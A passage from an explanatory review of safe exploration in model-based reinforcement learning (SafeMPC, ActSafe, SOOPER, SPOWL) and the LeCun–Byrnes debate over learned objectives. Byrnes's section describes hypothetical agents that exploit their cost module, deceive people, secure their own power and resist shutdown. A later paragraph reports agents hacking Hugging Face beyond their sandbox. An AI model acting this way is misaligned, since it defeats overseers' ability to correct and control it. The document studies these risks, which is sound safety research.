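| Random search without a constraint | 1.5% | 24.8% | 2.07 |
| MAP-Elites without a constraint | 3.0% | 25.6% | 2.12 |
| Safest model-free method on each task | 1.3% | 3.7% | 0.94 |

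On the Acrobot, the constraint prevented most of the violations that an ordinary planner would have caused. The pendulum results are less conclusive because the margins of error overlap. The model-free methods needed at least ten times as many steps to learn.

An unsafe rate of 1.1 per cent still means about two unsafe steps in a 200-step episode. Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model could easily lead the agent into unsafe states. GuSS used a deterministic model, which gives no measure of how reliable each prediction is. In the first 15 per cent of training, when the model had little data, GuSS's three planners spent between 1.9 and 3.8 per cent of their Acrobot steps in the unsafe zone.

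Even with a better model, GuSS could still violate constraints, because it plans only ten steps ahead and does not check whether a plan ends in a state the agent cannot recover from.

### Always keeping a way back

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) describes SafeMPC, a planner that accepts a plan only if it stays safe under every outcome possible under the model and ends where a fallback policy is known to be safe.

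The first step is to bound the model's error. Engineers supply an approximate physical model, and the agent learns a correction to it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is larger where the agent has less relevant data. If $z$ is a state and an action, $g(z)$ is the true correction, and $\mu(z)$ and $\sigma(z)$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation, then the method requires

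$$|\mu(z)-g(z)|\ \le\ \beta\,\sigma(z)$$

for each quantity the model predicts. The factor $\beta$ has to be large enough for this to hold everywhere at once with a probability of at least $1-\delta$.

Next, the planner predicts a region instead of a single state. It starts from the robot's present state and calculates a region $R_1$ that contains every state the robot could be in after one step. From every state in $R_1$ it calculates $R_2$, and so on up to the horizon $T$. Koller and colleagues use ellipsoids for these regions and make them slightly too large, so that the approximations never leave out a possible state. A plan is acceptable if

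$$R_k\subset\mathcal{X}\ \text{ for } k=1,\dots,T-1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_T\subset\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of permitted states, and $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$ is a smaller region where the fallback policy can keep the robot safe forever. The planner also checks that the motors can carry out the actions.

Suppose the parcel robot stands 6 metres from the ditch. Each step moves it one metre forward or back, with an error of up to 25 centimetres. Its fallback is to stand still, which is safe when it is 1.5 metres or more from the edge, where the ground is level.

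| Plan | Possible distances at the closest point | Possible distances at the end | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 forward | 2.25 to 3.75 m | 2.25 to 3.75 m | Yes |
| 4 forward | 1 to 3 m | 1 to 3 m | No, it may end on the slope |
| 4 forward, 1 back | 1 to 3 m | 1.75 to 4.25 m | Yes |
| 5 forward, 3 back | −0.25 to 2.25 m | 2 to 6 m | No, it may enter the ditch |

Under the third plan, the robot can visit the slope and collect data there because it already has a way back that works whatever the errors turn out to be.

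These regions can quickly become so large that the planner rejects nearly every plan. Koller and colleagues therefore let a plan include corrections, such as steering right if the robot has drifted left of the predicted centre. Because the planner accounts for these corrections, it can predict smaller regions.

The guarantee follows by induction. The robot starts inside $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$, where the fallback policy is safe, so it has a safe action at the first step. Now suppose that at some later step it is following an acceptable plan. It carries out the first action and searches again, and there are two possibilities:

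- **The search finds a new acceptable plan.** The robot switches to it, and its next action is safe.
- **The search finds nothing.** The robot continues with the rest of the old plan. This is still safe, because the old plan allowed for every state the robot could have reached. If the search keeps failing, the old plan eventually brings the robot into $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$, and the fallback policy takes over.

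In both cases the robot again has a safe action and a safe way to continue, so the same argument applies at the next step. The argument relies on the error bound, which holds throughout the run with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the whole run is safe with at least that probability.

A poor search can now make the robot slow but not unsafe. A short horizon can't lead it into an irrecoverable state either, because every plan includes a complete return to safety. The construction therefore solves the problems of horizon, scoring and search. The other conditions in the case for planning become assumptions:

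- **A safe starting region.** The designers need a region and a controller that is safe inside it. This controller can also gather the first data. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that such a pair is difficult to find for systems in general. Their 2019 paper relaxes the requirement a little, so that the controller may leave the region as long as it never violates a constraint.
- **Calibrated error bounds.** The theory gives a formula for $\beta$, but the designers have to supply a limit on how complicated the unknown correction can be. If the real ground changes more abruptly than they assumed, the bound may fail.
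- **Known constraints.** The planner needs to know exactly which states are forbidden, so this method doesn't learn what people consider unsafe. It also assumes that the robot can observe its true state, although the 2019 paper describes ways to allow for measurement errors.

Koller and colleagues tested the 2018 method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright while the planner looked for informative states. A controller designed from a simplified model of the pendulum gathered 25 initial samples. The planner could then visit uncertain states only if it had a return path.

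A horizon of four steps worked best. With one step, the planner could barely leave the safe region, while with five the predicted regions grew so large that it became too cautious, especially when it had little data. The researchers set $\beta$ to 2 instead of using the theoretical value, which can be conservative, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the experiment. They also measured how much information the planner gathered, which is evidence that it can explore under these constraints but doesn't test how often the guarantee fails.

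A fallback can also hurt performance if the planner doesn't take it into account. The 2019 paper gives an example that fits the parcel robot. Suppose an ordinary planner chooses to go left through the ditch, and a separate safety filter replaces this with the closest safe action, which is to stand still. The planner chooses left again at the next step, so the robot stands there forever, even though there is a good route to the right. To avoid this, Koller and colleagues plan two trajectories together, one that pursues the task over a long horizon and one that returns to safety. Both must begin with the same action. The robot then takes the best action that leaves it a way back to safety, which here is to go right.

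### Exploring to enlarge the safe set

A robot could satisfy SafeMPC's guarantee without ever leaving its starting region, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the robot will learn to perform well. ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, deliberately explores so that it can gradually allow a wider range of behaviour.

ActSafe starts with a set of policies that the designers know are safe, meaning that their expected cost is within the budget. It also keeps a set of world models that fit the data so far. For each policy, it calculates the expected cost under the worst of these models. During exploration, it chooses the policy that passes through the states it knows least about, as long as the worst-case cost stays within the budget:

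$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t \|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'}\ J_c(\pi,f')\le d$$

The models $f$ and $f'$ both come from the set of models that fit the data, and $J_c$ is the expected cost of an episode. ActSafe uses an optimistic estimate of what it might learn and a pessimistic estimate of harm.

Suppose the budget is 5 and a route near the ditch has a true expected cost of 3. If the worst plausible model puts the cost at 9, the robot is not yet allowed to take that route. It can drive on similar grass farther from the ditch, learn how its wheels grip, and rule out the worst models. Once the worst-case cost falls to 5, the route becomes available. After a set number of exploratory episodes, the agent stops seeking information and maximizes reward within the enlarged set of allowed routes.

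As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy after finitely many episodes, where "optimal" means the best of the policies that the agent can reach by expanding its original safe set in small steps. The agent won't find the best route if it lies beyond a region that the agent can never show to be safe.

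The proof assumes smooth dynamics of limited complexity, normally distributed noise, known reward and cost functions, and at least one safe policy at the start. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The guarantee applies to average cost, so individual episodes can exceed the budget.

The researchers describe the exact algorithm as difficult to implement, and they test two approximations instead. The first controls a simulated pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. It uses a Gaussian process as the world model and a refined version of CEM as the planner, so it has no trained policy. For each action sequence, it simulates several possible outcomes and takes the highest cost among them. A large penalty for exceeding the budget replaces the hard constraint. The constraints were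 meant to limit how fast the pendulum swung and how far the cart moved from the centre.

ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration on either task. A version that used the model's average prediction and an explorer with no safety constraint both incurred costs. This is good evidence that pessimism about the model can prevent violations, at least on small systems whose costs are known. However, ActSafe reached a lower final reward than both alternatives.

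In the second approximation, which learns from camera images, ActSafe trains a policy inside an ensemble of latent world models and adds a penalty for ensemble disagreement to the predicted cost. In Safety Gym, where a robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, it violated the constraint much less than three other methods, but earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. In versions of the tasks that rarely gave a reward, ActSafe exceeded the limit only once, on the goal task, and did much better than an agent that pursued reward alone.

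However, these agents first collected data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues compare this warm-up to an initial period under supervision, and say that a neural network with random initial weights can't be safe without prior knowledge. The warm-up was about 4 per cent of the 5 million training steps, but it lasted 200 episodes, in which the robot could hit anything. On a physical robot, it would fail the requirement that data collection itself be safe.

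### Handing control back in time

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, which starts from a cautious policy and uses it as a fallback. The designers might train this policy in a simulator or on recorded data. SOOPER trains a second policy to earn more reward and lets it control the agent as long as the fallback could still finish the episode within the budget.

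To check this, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come. The second policy may act only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far. $Q_c$ estimates the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action now and follows the fallback policy from then on. This estimate includes a penalty for steps where the world model's predictions are uncertain.

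Suppose the budget is 5, there is no discounting, and the robot has already incurred a cost of 3. If the proposed action followed by the fallback would add at most 1.5, the total would be at most 4.5, so the robot may go ahead. The action costs 0.5, which brings the total so far to 3.5. At the next step, the second policy proposes a riskier action, with an estimated future cost of 1.8. That would bring the total to 5.3, so the fallback takes over. It can stay within the budget because the previous check already included the cost of switching to it at this point. As in SafeMPC, the agent acts freely only while it has a safe way to continue.

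The second policy learns inside the world model, where a simulated episode ends as soon as the fallback would take over. The policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned. So it learns to avoid triggering the fallback when a better safe course exists, unlike the planner that kept walking up to the ditch. A bonus for exploring uncertain states leads it to gather data that make the cost estimates less pessimistic.

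Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also prove that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average performance approaches that of the best safe policy. ActSafe's guarantee covers only the final policy and allows poor performance during exploration.

Like ActSafe's proof, this one assumes smooth dynamics, normally distributed noise and a calibrated world model. It also makes the demanding assumption that, in every state, the fallback policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. A policy trained to drive in the middle of the yard may meet the budget there but be unable to recover from the edge of a ditch, where the second policy might take the robot.

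In simulation, the researchers trained fallback policies under slightly wrong dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under the correct ones. Across five tasks, SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. On each task, it performed about as well as, or better than, every other method that stayed within the limit. It also met the limit on an image-based cart-pole task and on a navigation task where the fallback policy was learned from 2 million recorded steps.

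The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller ran 60 times per second and had to handle delays in the motors and position measurements. The fallback policy came from a physics-based simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the fallback's reward and satisfied the cost constraint throughout. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, although keeping the average cost within a limit doesn't show that the car never hit a tyre. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states for future work, along with learning without resets between episodes.

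SOOPER and the image-based version of ActSafe both train a policy, but only SOOPER checks each action the policy proposes. ActSafe applies its constraint only during training, so if training overwrites what the policy learned about a hazard, nothing else stops the robot. In SOOPER, a bad policy leads to more use of the fallback. Safety then depends on $Q_c$, which is itself a trained network in the practical version. If $Q_c$ underestimates the cost of driving onto the bank, SOOPER switches to the fallback too late.

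### Switching between a plan and a trained policy

SPOWL, an agent by Latyshev and colleagues, relies on a cautious policy that it trains itself and that is not known to be safe. It carries out a planned action only if the action looks at least as good as the policy's on both reward and cost.

The researchers also found that fixed limits on a plan's predicted cost worked badly. A low limit stopped the agent from exploring, so it learned almost nothing, while a higher limit sharply increased violations. The right limit also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. SPOWL plans only three steps ahead, so allowing one violation per plan can allow about 70 in a 200-step episode. Adding a learned estimate of later costs helps, but early in training the policy is still unsafe, so the estimate is high and the planner rejects almost every plan.

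SPOWL therefore bases the limit on the trained policy. It simulates several action sequences from that policy and averages their predicted rewards and costs. The planner then looks for sequences with at least the average reward and no more than the average cost. If it finds none, it builds its plan from the policy's own sequences.

In the tests, more than 60 per cent of SPOWL's actions came from planning. Planning helped most in simple tasks and in one where the robot had to push an object, because the planner could predict that a badly placed object would cause trouble. The trained policy learned faster with a four-legged robot, whose movements are harder to predict. The combination usually did better than either alone.

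| Task | Agent | Reward per episode | Cost per episode | Average cost per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier navigation | SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| Easier navigation | TD-MPC2 (no safety constraint) | 27.5 | 52.3 | 0.052 |
| Harder navigation | SPOWL | 13.7 | 4.8 | 0.028 |
| Harder navigation | TD-MPC2 (no safety constraint) | 27.4 | 179.0 | 0.164 |

On the easier task, SPOWL avoided nearly all the safety cost and gave up almost no reward. But its safety cost per training step adds up to about 66,500 over 5 million steps. SPOWL chooses the safer of two actions, but early in training the robot may not have learned a safe one. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur before a good policy emerges.

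### The price of caution and the first safe policy

Safety constraints reduce reward for two reasons. Sometimes the forbidden region offers more reward. The Acrobot earned more by raising its tip into the unsafe zone, so any agent that obeyed the constraint had to earn less than one that ignored it, and more data can't recover that loss. In other cases, the agent gives up a safe and rewarding action because it can't yet show that the action is safe. That loss can shrink, as it did when the race car earned twice the reward of its fallback policy.

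A constraint can even increase reward, as it did on the pendulum task, where the planners in GuSS earned more than their unconstrained versions. Paolo and colleagues suggest that forbidding some angles roughly halved the search space and pushed the planners to swing in the better direction.

Each guarantee relies on outside knowledge, as expected from the impossibility results for unknown environments with traps. This knowledge is usually an initial safe policy.

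| Method | What chooses the actions | Where the first safe behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GuSS | Planner | Nowhere, since the first episode is random |
| SafeMPC | Planner, with a fallback | A controller based on approximate physics |
| ActSafe in theory | Policy from a set that passes the cost check | Policies that the designers know are safe |
| ActSafe with images | Trained policy | A warm-up period with no penalty for harm |
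| SOOPER | Trained policy, with a fallback | A simulator or recorded data |
| SPOWL | Planner or trained policy | Training itself, with violations along the way |

A policy from a simulator is only as safe as the simulator is accurate. SOOPER's theory assumes a known limit on the difference between the simulator and reality. If the simulator shows the bank beside the ditch as firm, and the assumed limit is too small to include soft mud, the fallback policy and the calculation that approves it will both be wrong about the bank. Recorded data that include the bank avoid this problem, but someone has to drive there to collect them.

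A first safe policy is harder to find for some machines than for others. A parcel robot that has stopped on level ground can usually stay there, so its designers may need only a reliable brake and a good estimate of its stopping distance. A helicopter in flight can stay in place only if its designers have already built a controller that can hover.

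## Whether a learned objective can restrain a much stronger planner

Fallback policies and forbidden zones work when designers can specify in advance which outcomes are harmful, such as a robot in a ditch or a car off the track. A general-purpose agent that plans in a broad world model could act on machines, money and people, and nobody can list every state it should avoid. Its objective has to score those states badly without a list, so at least part of it probably has to be learned. With a stronger planner, the objective also has to score more plans, including some no person would have thought of.

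### LeCun's case for safety by construction

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs the company AMI Labs, has made the best-known case that such an agent would be controllable. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent that runs the same loop as model-predictive control, with costs in place of rewards. The cost of a state $s$ is

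$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

The $IC_i$ are *intrinsic costs*, which designers hard-wire and training can't change. In a robot, they might rise when its battery runs low or something presses on it too hard. LeCun also suggests social terms, such as a cost for human pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also counts violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as intrinsic costs. The $TC_j$ are *critics*, trained networks that estimate later intrinsic costs as a value function estimates later rewards. The weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ set how much each term counts.

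LeCun argues that an objective is easier to engineer and more robust than a complete set of behaviours. A programmed response may fail when conditions change, but a planner can look for another way to achieve the same objective. In his slides from a 2024 talk at Harvard, he calls for systems that are "controllable & safe" by design, "not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024). He is contrasting them with large language models, whose behaviour developers adjust by further training.

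Yann LeCun went further in 2026. In a reply to Yoshua Bengio, who favours AI systems that predict and don't pursue goals, he wrote that AI systems should have goals and that, by construction, they "must abide by the safety guardrail constraints" (reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, 2026). According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that goal-driven systems could check safety constraints before acting. He acknowledged that this is not simple to build, but he considers it a matter of engineering.

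The design has an advantage over a trained policy, because designers know which component holds the objective and can check how it scored any plan. But it guarantees "by construction" only that the planner prefers plans with a low calculated cost, and three features of the 2022 design weaken even that guarantee.

First, the guardrails are terms in a sum, so a large enough gain in another term can outweigh them, as in the earlier example of a robot that accepts a fall for a quicker delivery. A guardrail the agent must obey has to be a hard constraint.

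Second, a module called the configurator sets the weights to suit the task. Suppose a plan saves time worth 4 but breaks a guardrail with a penalty of 10. With a weight of 1 on the guardrail, the planner rejects the plan. With a weight of 0.3, the weighted penalty is only 3, so the planner accepts the plan, although the intrinsic cost has not changed.

Third, the agent doesn't always plan. LeCun describes a faster mode, in which a policy network trained to imitate the planner picks actions without using the world model or the cost. In this mode, the guardrails affect behaviour only through what the network learned from them.

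Designers could fix all three problems by using hard constraints, locking the weights and checking every action of the policy network. These are engineering problems of the kind LeCun describes, and deciding what the fixed cost functions should measure is harder.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who works on this kind of agent. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he accepts that such an agent might turn out to be controllable, but objects that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost module. His argument has four premises.

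Part of the intrinsic cost has to be learned, because no known formula measures human welfare the way a sensor measures battery charge. The 2022 paper gives only a few phrases on how to do this, so Byrnes fills in a plausible method. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether it is in their company, whether they are happy, whether they are praising it, and whether they are in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers then freeze it and install it as an intrinsic cost. Freezing the network stops it from drifting but also preserves its errors.

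**The learned part has to generalize to situations unlike its training data.** The frozen network has to predict ratings for scenes people never rated, and the critic has to predict costs for plans the agent has never tried. For a robot arm in one factory, these scenes and plans may differ little from the training data. Byrnes is concerned with agents that could invent new technology, whose plans might change the world more than anything in that data.

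In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin until they thank it for continuing. The agent is with the people and interacting with them, and they are happy, full of praise and free of pain. If the network rates the scene this way, even the kindest plan could only tie with it. The network could answer all five questions correctly and still give this score, because the questions leave out most of what people care about. Byrnes thinks some failure of this general kind is likely, though he doesn't say that an agent would certainly do this.

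**A capable planner searches for situations that its objective scores too highly.** It selects the objective's overestimates in the same way that it selects the world model's, as described earlier. A capable agent can also create the inputs that its objective scores. Suppose the frozen network scores films of happy people highly. The agent could edit films until it found a strange texture that scored better than any real scene. Byrnes compares this to an *adversarial example*, an input designed to make a network give a wrong output, except that here the network is part of the agent that creates the input.

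The resulting plans may include deception or resistance to correction. If the world model predicts that people might not recharge the agent, a plan in which the agent secures its own power supply has a lower expected cost than one that depends on them. Charming people into recharging it might also work. An agent that looped its strange film would score better on its own objective if nobody could switch it off.

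Control, resources and continued operation are useful for a very wide range of goals, a pattern researchers call *instrumental convergence*. Removing hunger and pain from the cost module therefore doesn't solve the problem. Byrnes argues that even a goal as harmless as designing a better solar cell would lead an agent to seek control. The agent would seek it only as a means to something else, so this premise is compatible with LeCun's argument that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate.

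To block such plans, a guardrail against deception would have to learn what deception looks like, so the first two premises apply to it too. Human ratings are especially weak here, because a successful deception looks like an honest conversation to the person rating it.

### Replies, and what is still in dispute

One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the cost module reads the world model's latent state, not raw video. A latent state might describe "a person in distress" more directly than pixels do. Byrnes replied that this might reduce the first generalisation gap but wouldn't close it, and that it creates new difficulties. People would have to label states they can't interpret. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its latent states may change, but the cost module has to stay fixed.

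Another commenter suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into text, and slowing the world model's learning so that people could keep up with it. The commenter thought the model might then change little over any five-year period. These measures would make the objective easier to supervise but give up much of the benefit of an agent that learns.

The designers could instead penalise unfamiliar plans, as some of the planners described earlier do with ensemble disagreement. Byrnes sees some promise in this but doesn't know how to make it work. The obvious versions would stop the agent from learning new things or doing research, which is a large part of what people want from such an agent. A parcel robot loses little by staying on familiar grass, but an agent asked for a new solar cell design has to consider plans that nobody has tried.

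*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes changes to LeCun's architecture in response to Byrnes. It concedes that the problem of plans that exploit the critic is unsolved even in humans, who also talk themselves into clever but terrible ideas. Without claiming to solve the problem, it recommends that agents rely more on scientific models than on intuitive guesses, and that people and AI systems continually compare and correct their models.

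LeCun's answer is mainly about how AI will develop. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report on the Seoul event, 박 (2026) quotes him as saying that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He expects gradual progress in many fields, so that no AI with superhuman powers suddenly appears. If he is right, designers will see weak planners exploit the objectives they are given in minor ways and can repair those objectives before stronger planners arrive.

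Byrnes doubts that such repairs would work. He argues that engineers wouldn't know how to fix the fault even if they had a small system that reliably showed it, because making networks robust to inputs chosen to fool them is an unsolved problem in machine learning. He also worries that if research on everything except the cost module advances first, people may learn how to build powerful agents before they know how to make them safe. He grants that kind humans show that a brain-like system can be kind, but their kindness may depend on growing up in a human body and a human community.

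The third premise has the most experimental support, because planners and trained policies already exploit learned models in small simulations. The second is hard to deny for an agent that does original research, though much easier for one that stays in a factory. Whether the first holds depends on how much designers can do with simple fixed rules. A rule such as "keep at least a metre from people" requires little learning beyond how to detect people, but it doesn't prevent fraud.

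The fourth premise is the most disputed. It holds only if the agent's world model includes people's beliefs and the effects of switching the agent off, and its search is good enough to use that information. The argument shows why plans that score well on the agent's objective might include deception. It doesn't show how often the best-scoring plan would be deceptive, or whether a modest guardrail would make honest plans score better.

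### Exploring to find out whether the objective is right

An agent could in principle discover that its objective is wrong and ask for a better one. In his exchange with Rohin Shah, Evan Hubinger distinguished *capability exploration*, in which an agent looks for better ways to pursue the objective it already has, from *objective exploration*, in which it tries to find out whether that objective is the intended one.

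Hubinger's example is an agent that should reach the end of a maze but has learned to look for a green arrow. In a larger maze where the arrow is not at the end, capability exploration makes the agent better at finding the arrow but gives it no reason to try both places to see which one its designers meant. He considers this the most worrying case because the agent becomes more competent in new surroundings while its objective stays wrong.

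ReQueST has been classed among methods that restrain capability exploration. That description fits the finished agent, but ReQueST also explores the objective by asking the user questions, which stop once the planner takes over with a fixed reward model.

This example shows why the planner no longer asks. Suppose the parcel robot can cross a flower bed or go round it. If it crosses, there is an 80 per cent chance that nobody minds and a 20 per cent chance that the gardener minds a great deal.

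| Choice | Value if nobody minds | Value if the gardener minds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bed | 3 | −10 | 0.4 |
| Go round | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask, then choose | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |

A planner with a fixed reward model gets only one score for each route. If the model averages its networks' predictions, as ReQueST's does, crossing the bed scores 0.4 and going round it scores 1, so the robot goes round. It doesn't ask first, because asking would take time without changing either score. If the model has wrongly learned that nobody minds the robot crossing the bed, the robot crosses it, again without asking.

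A planner that keeps the two possibilities separate can calculate what the answer is worth. If $\theta$ stands for a possible objective and $a$ for a choice of route, this *value of information* is

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_a R_\theta(a)\big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[R_\theta(a)\big]$$

The first term is the average result if the robot learns the true objective before it chooses, and the second is the best average result if it doesn't. Here the difference is 2.6 − 1 = 1.6, so the robot should ask whenever asking reduces the result by less than 1.6.

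A planner that is uncertain about its objective will ask a person only if it considers plans that branch on the answer and its world model predicts that the answer reveals something about the objective. The planners described so far compare fixed lists of actions, such as "ask, then cross" and "ask, then go round". Those two plans are worth 0.4 and 1, each minus the penalty for asking, so neither beats going round without asking.

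Shah thought objective exploration should work like capability exploration, by weighing the value of information against the drawbacks of gathering it. An agent would explore its objective if it were uncertain about it, and if that uncertainty were correct, acting optimally under it would be right. But he assumed a well-specified set of possible objectives with a probability for each. Without one, he said, there is no proper way to explore the objective, just as there is no proper way to explore a world without prior expectations about what it might contain.

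Hubinger thought this left most of the problem open. It wasn't obvious to him what such an agent would look like, how to build one, how to verify success, or which probabilities the agent should start with.

In the flower bed example, the robot's choice depends heavily on those probabilities. If it starts with a 1 per cent chance that the gardener minds, crossing has an average value of 2.87, and asking first has an average value of 2.98 before any penalty for asking. Asking therefore adds only 0.11, so if the penalty is 0.2, the robot drives across the flowers without asking. If the true objective isn't among the possibilities the robot considers, no question about the others will reveal it.

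Uncertainty also bears on Byrnes's fourth premise. When a person tries to stop an uncertain agent, the attempt is evidence that the present plan is bad, so the agent has a reason to allow it that an agent with a fixed objective lacks. Hubinger argued that an agent with a fixed objective should welcome changes that help it pursue that objective but not changes to the objective itself. Shah disagreed that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce this attitude, because it rewards an agent only for results within an episode. He allowed that an algorithm that planned across episodes might naturally explore for the sake of later ones, though he thought it would be a strange thing to build. A general-purpose planner with a long horizon and no clear episodes might come close to such an algorithm.

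### What present systems can show

V-JEPA 2, the world model for robot arms described earlier, is among the existing systems closest to LeCun's design. It shows that planning in a learned latent space can control real hardware. Its planner scores actions by how close they bring the predicted scene to an image of the desired result. That score contains no guardrail, so success at moving an object does not measure safety. The arm also cannot deceive anyone or secure its own power supply, so its behaviour cannot test the fourth premise.

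Agents that use websites could face something closer to the general problem. They may be unable to undo a purchase or a sent message. An agent could first have a language model predict the next page, score that prediction, and click only if the result looked right. This would be planning by simulation, as when the parcel robot simulates its fall.

The share of tasks such an agent completed would be a poor measure of its safety. An agent could finish 90 per cent of its tasks and make an unwanted purchase in the other 10 per cent, or make no harmful mistakes only because no task allowed one. A safety test would have to count the harmful irreversible actions the agent takes with and without the simulation. It would also have to include pages where the language model predicts the consequences of actions badly, such as a page where the button that starts a yearly subscription is labelled only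 "Continue".

In one of the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's view that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do, in badly designed sandboxes. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the attack. But his explanation also fits Byrnes's concern, since an agent that does exactly what its objective specifies is dangerous when the objective leaves something out. The incident doesn't test LeCun's architecture, because he proposes it as a replacement for the language models behind such agents.

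Better world models alone won't settle the question because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a latent state can contain enough information to predict reward but still omit information the agent needs to act safely.

A more direct test would be to train a guardrail, freeze it, and then strengthen the planner in stages while measuring harm independently. If harm stayed low as the search widened and the horizon grew, that would support LeCun. If the guardrail's costs stayed low while the measured harm rose, that would support Byrnes's third premise. Younger's comparison of narrower and wider searches was a small version of this test, but its results were inconclusive.
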